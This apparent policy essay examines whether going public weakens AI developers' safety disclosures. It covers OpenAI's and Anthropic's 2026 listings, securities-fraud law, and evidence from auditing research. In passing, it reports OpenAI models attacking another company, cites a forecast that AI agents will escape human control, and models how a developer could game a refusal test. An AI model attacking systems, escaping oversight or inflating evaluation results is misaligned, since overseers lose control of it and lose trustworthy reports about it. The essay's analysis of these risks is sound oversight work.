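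OpenAI's own finances explain its delay better than market conditions do. Anthropic had just overtaken it in quarterly revenue, OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, and several executives had left. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A company whose growth has just started to recover has good reason to wait until investors can see a few better quarters. Market conditions are also a plausible reason, since markets were choppy and the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, but Anthropic faced the same markets and sold its shares above its first price range.

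Private funding made it easier for OpenAI to delay its listing. Friar told staff that the $122 billion the company had raised in March gave it flexibility on timing. Within days of Altman's interview, newspapers reported early talks about another private round (reports collected in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). One person familiar with the talks said the round could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

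OpenAI had probably moved its listing to 2027 for business reasons before Altman spoke, and safety concerns made him more willing to say so publicly. His explanation may still have been sincere. Going public soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been awkward for both business and safety reasons, so the two are hard to separate.

The private round also makes OpenAI a poor example of a company that isn't selling shares. OpenAI was negotiating its valuation with investors throughout the autumn, so it had a reason to look good to them. Comparing it with Anthropic could at best show whether selling shares to the public has a different effect from selling them privately.

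### The contrast in early September

At the start of September, OpenAI stressed how dangerous its new model was, while Anthropic relaxed safeguards that its customers disliked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted access and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted in an essay that future AI agents would escape human control and pay for their own computing.

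Axios reported that Anthropic's updated models would interrupt far fewer medical and biology questions and, for some users, make roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic was also closer to listing, so the contrast looks like evidence that developers become less cautious as an offering approaches.

However, the two companies' models and circumstances differed. OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the critical threshold, and OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule this out for Astra. Its models had also recently attacked another company, so it had more need to reassure governments. If better software now distinguishes a student's question from a terrorist's, Anthropic can interrupt fewer people without making its models more dangerous. An outside evaluator could check this by sending the same harmful requests to the old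 and new versions.

The direction of a change also doesn't show which company is more careful. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards used to interrupt 20 of every 1,000 biology questions and now interrupt 3, while OpenAI's went from 1 to 2. Anthropic has become less strict and OpenAI stricter, but Anthropic still interrupts more questions.

OpenAI's warnings might even have helped it raise money. By mid-September it was citing Astra as one reason it deserved a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion. Investors may have read the restrictions as evidence that the model was powerful. If so, the contrast would be between two ways of impressing investors.

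The comparison also depends on when it is made. On September 12, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company, and its chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Someone comparing the companies that weekend might have concluded that Anthropic, which was closer to listing, was being at least as cautious as OpenAI. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, which would provide a stronger test. If offerings weaken safeguards, we would expect OpenAI to start relaxing its own as the date approaches, even without technical improvements that justify it.

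### What happened after Anthropic listed

Anthropic had been listed for only 16 days by December 5, which is too short to judge its conduct. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a 16-day period would include one only about 9% to 18% of the time. Lock-ups also kept many insiders from selling, so they had the same interest in a high share price as before the listing.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold more than $280 million of shares in the offering, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Each extra dollar on the offer price was therefore worth about $3.4 million to each of them before fees. They also kept much larger holdings, so they still had an interest in the share price after the offering.

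Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Commentators mostly blamed a wider sell-off in technology shares and a price of about 40 times the past year's sales, rather than safety. By December 2 the shares were back at about $110 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*).

To measure how investors react to safety news, researchers would have to remove such general movements. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reported that Anthropic's shares fell 9% on the morning of November 24, only about one percentage point more than those of the AI computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius. A day earlier, Anthropic's shares had fallen while the Nasdaq 100 index rose 5.8% (Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market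 Sizzles*), so the market can't explain that fall. Index funds were also about to buy many of the shares regardless of the news.

The closest thing to a reaction to safety news came on December 3, when the shares reached a record $123.18 during trading and American agencies said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)). Relief about regulation might have helped, but the shares had been rising for over a week. Amir and colleagues found an average fall of 3.6% when outsiders discovered a hidden cyberattack, and a fall of that size would be hard to detect among swings this large.

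Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to whether the market prefers safety to speed, although SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested before the listing that a premium valuation would indicate this preference. The price rose by two thirds from its low to its record in under ten days, and nobody's opinion of Anthropic's safety work is likely to have changed that much.

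There were no prominent reports of a shareholder lawsuit over the listing by early December. This is weak evidence that the prospectus was accurate, because buyers at the offer price were in profit again within two weeks and had less reason to sue. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry was already open when Anthropic filed publicly, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), so the inquiry's outcome would not be a consequence of going public.

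### Other changes in the same year

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a new law only if the law affects every developer equally. A safety law is likely to affect the least transparent companies most. Suppose such a law raised Google DeepMind's transparency score from 43% to 60% and left Anthropic's at 77%. The estimated effect of Anthropic's listing would then be a loss of 17 points, even though Anthropic's score had not changed.

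The incidents of 2026 affected developers unequally too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training of new models for two weeks and added more monitoring of its agents, according to Fortune (2026). If this improved OpenAI's reporting, Anthropic's would look worse by comparison. Only Anthropic was in a dispute with the US military over safeguards, and its filing listed conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported. The dispute overlapped with Anthropic's preparations to list, so comparing it with other companies cannot show how it would have behaved without the dispute.

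Google, Meta and SpaceX also depend less on their AI models than Anthropic does. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) calls Anthropic the first purely frontier-model company to go public. SpaceX's longer record since June may therefore be weak evidence of how a listing affects a company like Anthropic.

Even with better data, there would be too few companies to compare. If researchers ranked the five developers by how much their safety reporting had deteriorated, the two that listed in 2026 would come out worst one time in ten even if listing had no effect, because five companies form ten possible pairs. Adding Zhipu and MiniMax would make four new listings among seven developers and reduce the chance of all four ranking worst to one in 35, but those two report under different rules and listed almost a year before Anthropic.

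## Legal liability for what a company says

In the simple model of exaggeration, a manager exaggerates less when the expected penalty is higher. American securities law sets much of that penalty, which depends heavily on where the statement appears. A false sentence in a registration statement can make a company liable even if everyone there believed it. If the same sentence appears only on the company's website, investors generally have to prove that someone knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

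### False statements in a registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Those who buy within roughly a year of the statement taking effect don't have to show that they relied on it. The company has almost no defence except that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the loss.

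Directors and underwriters are liable too, but they have a due-diligence defence if they can prove that they investigated as carefully as a prudent person would with their own property and had good reason to believe the document. If a prospectus stated that a model had passed a safety test, the banks' lawyers would presumably ask to see the result. The Information notes that companies usually promise to cover the banks' losses from such lawsuits, but advisers tend to be cautious anyway.

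Under Section 11, buyers can recover only losses below the offer price. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had been misleading and someone bought at $97 on the first day, $14 above the offer price, then sold at $81.91 on November 24. That person would have lost about $15 a share but could have claimed at most $1.09. A buyer who sued while still holding shares worth $110 could have claimed nothing. A company whose shares stay above the offer price therefore faces little liability under Section 11.

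Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the error, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic's IPO, that final deadline falls in November 2029. If a flaw in its safety testing were discovered in 2030, buyers could no longer sue under Section 11.

Investors suing under Section 11 must also show that their shares were among those sold under the registration statement. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2023 in a case about Slack, which had listed without an underwritten offering. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, SEC chair Paul Atkins acknowledged that buyers may now struggle to bring Section 11 claims after such direct listings. Anthropic's IPO could raise a milder form of the problem, because current and former staff could sell up to 315 million other shares on the first day of trading. People who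 bought on the exchange may be unable to show where their shares came from, unlike funds that bought in the IPO itself.

### Fraud, materiality and opinions

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, also covers what a company publishes outside its prospectus. Investors have to prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and that it caused their loss. They also have to show reliance, though courts often presume it when shares trade on a large exchange. Their complaint must make intent look at least as likely as an innocent explanation before they can demand internal documents. When the claim is about a safety test, the best evidence of intent is usually in those documents, so investors may need a leak or a former employee to meet that standard.

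A company that says nothing is usually safe under this rule. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that leaving something out is fraud only if it makes another statement misleading. A developer that ran twelve tests would not break the rule by publishing nothing, but it might if it published only the eight good results and described them as its full evaluation. This gives a developer with mixed results a legal reason to publish less.

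A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. Suppose a bad test result creates a 20% chance of a delay that would reduce the company's value by $5 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is 20% of a company worth $5 billion but less than 0.1% of one worth $1.5 trillion. The same safety problem can therefore become immaterial as a developer grows, unless it also affects how investors judge management's honesty.

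Courts judge opinions by a separate test, which comes from *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it was based on. If a developer writes "we believe this model is safe", readers will probably assume that someone tested it, so the statement could be misleading if no one did.

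Courts also dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. SpaceX's prospectus described the company as "the most ambitious, vertically integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth". A court could hardly establish whether this is true. A false claim that Grok had passed a particular test would be much riskier for SpaceX.

### Forecasts before and after the IPO

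Since 1995, a safe harbor has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can qualify by identifying a statement as a forecast and adding meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The company is also protected if investors cannot prove that the executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false. The safe harbor covers product plans as well as financial projections, so it would often cover predictions about a developer's next model.

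The statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs. The usual justification is that buyers have no public record to judge management's forecasts against, and the company has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. SpaceX therefore took a greater legal risk by predicting a "step change" in Grok's intelligence in its prospectus than it would by repeating the prediction to shareholders now. It still had some protection, because courts have developed a similar doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says private companies can use too.

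The law professor Amanda Rose argues that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management projections in IPOs, to investors' detriment. Sidley Austin (2026), a law firm that advises companies on IPOs, told the SEC that companies generally remove financial forecasts from their roadshow materials, even though management relies on those forecasts internally. Despite the exclusion, SpaceX claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion. The exclusion may do more to discourage figures that investors could later check than to discourage sweeping claims about the future.

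Capability forecasts will probably become bolder after a listing, when the safe harbor starts to apply. A newly listed developer could predict that AI will do most of its research within a year and add specific warnings about why this might not happen. Many courts would then protect the forecast even if executives privately doubted it. The safe harbor does not cover statements about what a model can already do.

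Congress let the SEC change the IPO exclusion by rule. In July 2026, Sidley Austin asked the SEC to allow forecasts in IPO filings and hold them to a standard like the safe harbor's. In his May speech on reforming IPOs, Atkins discussed the quiet period and direct listings but did not mention forecasts.

### Whether a system card can count as an offer

The quiet period exists because the law restricts how a company may offer shares before buyers have a prospectus. An "offer" can include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. A company may not make any offers before it files publicly, and submitting a confidential draft does not count. After filing, it may make spoken offers, but the rules still restrict written ones. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a former investment banker with a stake in Anthropic, points out that the restrictions therefore loosen after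 the public filing.

Investors who buy shares from a seller that broke these rules can sue to return the shares for a refund with interest. In practice, the SEC may only require more disclosure. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before its 2004 IPO, Google satisfied the SEC by printing the whole interview in its prospectus.

Rule 169 in the Code of Federal Regulations lets companies that are about to list keep publishing ordinary business information. The table applies the rule's main conditions to two kinds of safety document.

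| Condition | System card from a developer that always publishes one | A developer's first incident report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has published this kind of information before | Yes | Doubtful |
| The timing and form match past practice | Yes, if it appears with the model as usual | Doubtful |
| The usual staff provide it, for people other than investors | Probably | Probably |
| It contains factual business information | Test results do; predictions about later models may not | Yes |
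| It does not mention the offering or form part of the sales effort | Yes, if the company keeps the two apart | Yes, if the company keeps the two apart |

An ordinary system card should therefore qualify under Rule 169. The first incident report might not, but failing to meet the rule doesn't automatically make a document an offer, and a report of a serious failure is unlikely to promote shares. A report that a new model can break into almost any computer system is a harder case, since investors may take it as an advertisement.

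Anthropic also published good news during the quiet period. On August 17 it announced that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, without mentioning the offering. Financial Samurai thinks the company relied on the exception for ordinary business information, although revenue is among the facts that interest investors most.

Lawyers complain that the rules make companies too cautious. Another safe harbor protects statements made more than 30 days before filing, but Sidley Austin notes that companies often don't know when they will file, so they stay quiet longer than the law requires. Peinsipp, Avina and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Cooley, add that messages meant for customers or employees now easily reach investors through social media, and they want a new safe harbor for such messages. Both firms represent companies that would benefit from looser rules.

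The worst effect on safety publication is probably that Rule 169 favours past practice. A developer that has published thin system cards for years can safely publish another, while its lawyers may worry about a longer, more candid report in a new format. But the rules did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from disclosing their 2026 incidents while they were preparing to list, and the quiet period is a weak excuse for skipping a routine system card.

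Rule 169 determines only whether a document counts as an offer or a prospectus, so it gives no protection against a fraud claim if a system card is false.

### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into customers' systems, including those of American government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security since its IPO in 2018.

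Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website. The company claimed there that it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, developed software securely, monitored its network, and had adequate password rules and access controls, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). The SEC alleged that the company and Brown knew of widespread, persistent failures in all of these areas.

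In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the SEC's fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed and dismissed most of the others, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*. At this stage he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. He dismissed the claims over press releases and blog posts because the statements were too general to mislead investors, according to McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*. He also dismissed the claims over the company's risk factors, its first reports of the attack and its accounting controls.

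SolarWinds argued that it wrote the Security Statement for customers rather than investors. Engelmayer rejected the argument because anyone could read the statement on the public website, which made it part of the total mix of information available to investors (Mondaq, *Partial Motion to Dismiss Granted in SolarWinds*). Developers could not rely on the same argument to defend a false system card.

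The SEC's case weakened in 2025, when the agency conceded that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the Security Statement, including password rules, role-based access and security testing, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The parties announced a settlement in principle in July, and on November 20 the SEC permanently dropped the whole case. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), described this as an exercise of its discretion. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. Shareholders had already settled their lawsuit against SolarWinds for $26 million.

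The 2024 ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests how they might treat a safety framework. "We take safety seriously" resembles the vague statements that Engelmayer dismissed. "We test every model for biological risks before release" is closer to a claim about passwords, because internal records can show that it is false. The SEC's later concession points to a likely defence. A developer that tested 19 of its 20 models could argue that testing was its practice and that the missing test was a lapse.

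Promises about the future are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. If Anthropic promises to delay a model under certain conditions and later openly withdraws the promise, investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep it. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to replace specific descriptions of its testing with broad statements of intent. California's SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, so they cannot say nothing.

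### Whether lawsuits restrain companies

DuCharme, Malatesta and Sefcik (2004), in *Earnings Management, Stock Issues, and Shareholder Lawsuits*, found that abnormal accruals around share offerings were especially high at companies whose offerings later led to lawsuits, and that higher accruals went with larger settlements. Lawsuits therefore seem to penalise inflated accounts, but the threat of a lawsuit did not stop these companies from inflating theirs. Investors also tend to sue after large price falls, which were more common at companies with high accruals. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to know how many other companies behaved better because they feared a lawsuit.

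There is better evidence that companies protect themselves against lawsuits. Hanley and Hoberg (2012), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, compared successive versions of companies' prospectuses and concluded that companies do this either by disclosing more or by setting a lower offer price. Stronger disclosure went with a lower risk of every kind of lawsuit they examined. A low price helped only against Section 11 lawsuits, the kind most damaging to underwriters. This makes sense because Section 11 measures losses from the offer price.

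Additional disclosure can give investors useful facts or just defensive padding. SEC Chair Paul Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). In February 2026 he suggested protecting companies that leave out generic risks, though The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026) noted that he gave few details. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the protection would cover publicised events likely to affect most companies. An AI catastrophe could count as such an event for a supermarket, but a frontier developer should not be able to treat its own models as a generic risk.

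Sidley Austin also proposed limiting risk factors to perhaps 20 or 25 pages. Under that limit, Anthropic would have had to cut about three quarters of its 93 pages. That might have removed a lot of boilerplate, but the company would have chosen what to keep, and it could have dropped the admissions about its safeguards, which were among the most awkward passages.

Other changes could weaken the threat of lawsuits. In September 2025 the SEC announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration* (2025) that it would no longer delay an offering because the company required shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration. The commissioners voted 3–1, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). The SEC had long resisted such clauses because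 the Securities Act forbids buyers from waiving the Act's protections. Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) notes that state law may still limit the clauses.

SpaceX has some arbitration requirements and other restrictions on shareholder lawsuits. If such terms also prevent shareholders from bringing claims as a group, small investors will rarely bring one. Someone who lost $8 a share on 200 shares would have $1,600 at stake, far less than the cost of proving what a developer knew about a safety test. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public would be less likely to see the developer's internal documents.

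In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting newly listed companies sell more shares through a fast procedure that they currently have to wait a year to use. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues expect in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that a very large company could then start selling more shares almost immediately after its IPO. The proposal would also give listed companies more freedom in what they say around later offerings. The liability rules would remain, but underwriters might have less time before each sale to check a company's safety claims about a new model.

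Liability probably makes companies more careful about specific facts, especially in a prospectus. It does much less to discourage vague promises, and it may encourage them to say nothing about mixed results.

### A test run on an earlier version

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80 and says in its registration statement that its newest model "passed" a test of whether it would help people make biological weapons. The company ran the test in March, then trained the model further and released it in June without repeating the test. In December, outside researchers find that the released version fails. The shares fall from $80 to $68, and the company proves that a general market decline caused $4 of the drop. Buyers could recover $8 a share, or $800 million.

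The company could argue that the statement was accurate because a version of the model did pass. But most readers would assume the result applied to the version on sale, so a court could well find the statement misleading. The fall in the share price would help show that the statement was material. What else investors would have to prove depends on where it appeared.

| Where the developer made the claim | Who can sue | What they must prove about knowledge or care |
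| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration statement | Buyers who can trace their shares to it | Nothing about the company's knowledge; directors and underwriters must prove due diligence |
| Roadshow presentation | People who bought from the seller that used it | Nothing; the seller must prove that reasonable care would not have revealed the error |
| System card on the website | People who bought shares at a price inflated by the claim | The company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless |

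If the claim appeared only in the system card, the case might depend on a single internal message. Testers who sincerely thought the extra training had changed nothing relevant would have made a mistake, but not committed fraud. If a colleague had warned them that the final version no longer refused dangerous requests, investors would have a much stronger case. The developer could not avoid liability by writing "we believe the model is safe" if it knew readers would assume it had tested the released version.

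An outside evaluator could also become liable under Section 11 if it agreed to be named in the registration statement as an expert who had certified the result. Directors and banks would then not have to check the result as thoroughly themselves. Evaluators might reasonably refuse, or charge much more for their work.

Suppose a criminal uses the model to make a toxin that causes $3 billion of harm. Victims who never bought the shares have no claim under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5. They could sue for negligence or over a defective product, but they would have to prove that the developer was responsible for injuries a criminal inflicted. The false claim might help them as evidence, but showing that it misled investors would not be enough to win. The company would also have to pay shareholders the $800 million from the same funds it would use to compensate victims, unless insurance covered it.

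Shareholders might have no claim either. If investors had taken the failed test as proof of a more powerful model, the shares might have risen to $90, and buyers would have no loss to recover. The SEC could still sue over the false statement, but the victims would get no compensation under the securities laws.

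## Audits and outside review

Investors can sue over a false safety claim only after someone discovers it is false. Auditors check a company's accounts before investors rely on them, but they don't check its safety reports.

### What a financial auditor does

An auditor compares the accounts with a written standard, which determines, for example, when a software company may count a licence as revenue. The auditor reads the company's records of a sale and can also write to the customer to confirm what it owes.

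Auditors check only a sample. Suppose a company has 40,000 invoices and the auditor picks 60 at random. If 5% of the invoices are false, the auditor has about a 5% chance of picking none of the false ones. If 0.5% are false, the chance is 74%. Auditors therefore concentrate on large items and on those that managers have most reason to inflate.

Investors can also sue an auditor over its opinion. If audited accounts in a registration statement are materially wrong, the auditor has to prove it investigated with reasonable care. For later annual reports, investors usually have to prove the auditor knew about the error or was reckless. An audit firm therefore takes a greater legal risk on an IPO than on the following year's accounts.

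Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, used this difference to study how liability affects auditors. Audited accruals were negative before the IPO and lower than afterwards, and they found little sign that auditors let companies inflate profits to raise the offer price. Ertimur and colleagues later found a consistent pattern, with abnormal accruals appearing after the IPO rather than before it. Some of the rise probably comes from companies spending their IPO proceeds on inventory and customer credit, so the comparison may overstate the auditors' influence.

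Auditors also charged more for IPOs than for later audits, and a substantial part of the IPO fee was linked to their legal exposure. Companies may have been paying for more careful work, the auditor's risk of being sued, or both.

Auditors face pressure from a regulator as well as from lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* found that the threat of lawsuits made less difference to audit quality where auditors faced more risk from the regulator. The result was similar when the study measured quality by audit fees, corrections to past accounts, or how often clients reported suspiciously small profits. Inspections therefore seem to partly substitute for lawsuits, although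 this doesn't establish how much they improve audits overall. This is encouraging for AI safety because an inspector could repeat some of an evaluator's tests, even though investors would rarely have grounds to sue the evaluator.

### The regulator's questions before an IPO

Before a share offering, SEC staff question the company about its prospectus. *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process*, a 2016 working paper by Lowry, Michaely and Volkova, reports that the staff wrote an average of 3.8 letters to each company, and that companies then added disclosure on the topics the staff had raised.

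The staff's questions were most often about how companies decide when to record revenue. The published version, *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process* (2020), found that more concern about this topic was associated with larger sales by existing shareholders, lower returns after the IPO and a higher chance that the company withdrew its offering. Investors had not discovered the problem on their own. The staff's questions therefore seem to identify weak companies fairly well, though they also delay the offerings.

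SpaceX's review was unusually detailed. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026) report in *Post-mortem* that the first letter, sent on April 24, contained 56 comments, while a recent sample of 50 IPOs had an average of 22 and a maximum of 45. But SpaceX is also unusually complicated, and Alibaba received 86 comments in 2014. McKenna and Usvyatsky compared SpaceX's confidential draft with the public version in May, and later matched several of the changes to the staff's comments. These included changes to the risk factors, the number of monthly users and the useful lives of equipment, which matter for a company that owns many AI chips.

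Buyers in the IPO could not read the SEC staff's letters, because the SEC released them on July 13, a month after the listing. Research cited in the National Law Review suggests that the offer price may not fully reflect the staff's concerns. The SEC keeps such letters confidential for at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so those about Anthropic cannot appear before mid-December.

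SEC staff can get a company to explain itself better by sending it a letter, but they do not go to the company and rerun its tests. If a developer writes that its safeguards have failed before, the staff can ask for examples. But they could not have found the break-in that Anthropic itself overlooked for seven months.

### When checking the report changes the work

Stricter audits may also push companies from accrual management into real activities management, as seems to have happened around seasoned offerings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys looked for the same shift among companies in general in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (2008). Their 2007 draft covers 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. Abnormal accruals grew until the accounting scandals of 2000 and 2001 and fell after the Act, mostly because companies made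 fewer adjustments that raised profit. Real activities management had been declining over the longer term but was higher after the Act.

The draft also looks at companies that barely avoided a loss, barely matched the previous year's profit, or beat analysts' forecasts by no more than a cent a share. After the Act, such companies used accruals less and real activities management more than similar companies had before it. But in both periods they used real activities management less than other companies did, which is odd if it helped them reach their targets. Real activities management had also risen during the scandals, before Congress passed the Act. Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the changes to the law alone, because the scandals had also made investors, auditors and managers more cautious.

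Later studies weaken the finding further. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices in the study's design. They also found that companies substituted one method for the other less after the Act than before it. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that both methods declined at first, but accrual management later returned to its old level while real activities management stayed lower. Substitution is therefore plausible, but it may not follow every new audit rule.

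Whether substitution happens probably depends on the company's goal. If each extra unit of good news raises the share price by the same amount, making one kind of distortion harder gives the company no reason to do more of another. A company that has to reach a fixed target does have a reason, because it must make up the shortfall.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 90% of dangerous requests, and it currently refuses 80%. The developer can gain some of the missing 10 points by grading the answers generously (g). It can gain the rest by training the model on questions very similar to those in the test (t), which raises the score without making the model much safer. Let the cost be:

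g²/2 + 4t²/2, where g + t = 10

The developer's cheapest way to add 10 points is to take 8 from generous grading and 2 from narrow training, at a cost of 40. If an audit makes generous grading four times as expensive, the developer takes 5 points from each, at a cost of 100, and still reports a score of 90%. Auditors who check only the grading will find a smaller error than before, although the model is still well below the standard.

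The audit can still help. Suppose it raises the cost of cheating from 40 to 100. A developer that values passing the test at 90 would no longer gain by cheating, so it would have to improve the model or delay the release. A developer that needs the release more urgently might cheat in a different way instead, and this is more likely if it has promised investors a new model before its share sale.

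Reviewers can limit substitution by checking the safety work as well as the report. They could compare how many people tested this model and the previous one, how long the testers had, and which tests they dropped. Reviewers could also write some test questions and keep them secret from the team that trains the model.

### A trial with randomly assigned auditors

Checking a wider range of work will not help much if the reviewer wants to please the company. The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with factories in India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

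Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

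Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
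- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares their readings with the auditors' reports. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

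| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported any pollutant as within the limit than the colleges did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges found that 41% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and adjusting for this lowers the estimated improvement from 23 to 19 percentage points.

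Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the change in reporting did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

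Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The changes probably depend on one another. For example, if auditors were assigned at random but nobody rechecked their readings, a plant could still bribe its auditor. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the pay had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed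 at that point.

Other evidence suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

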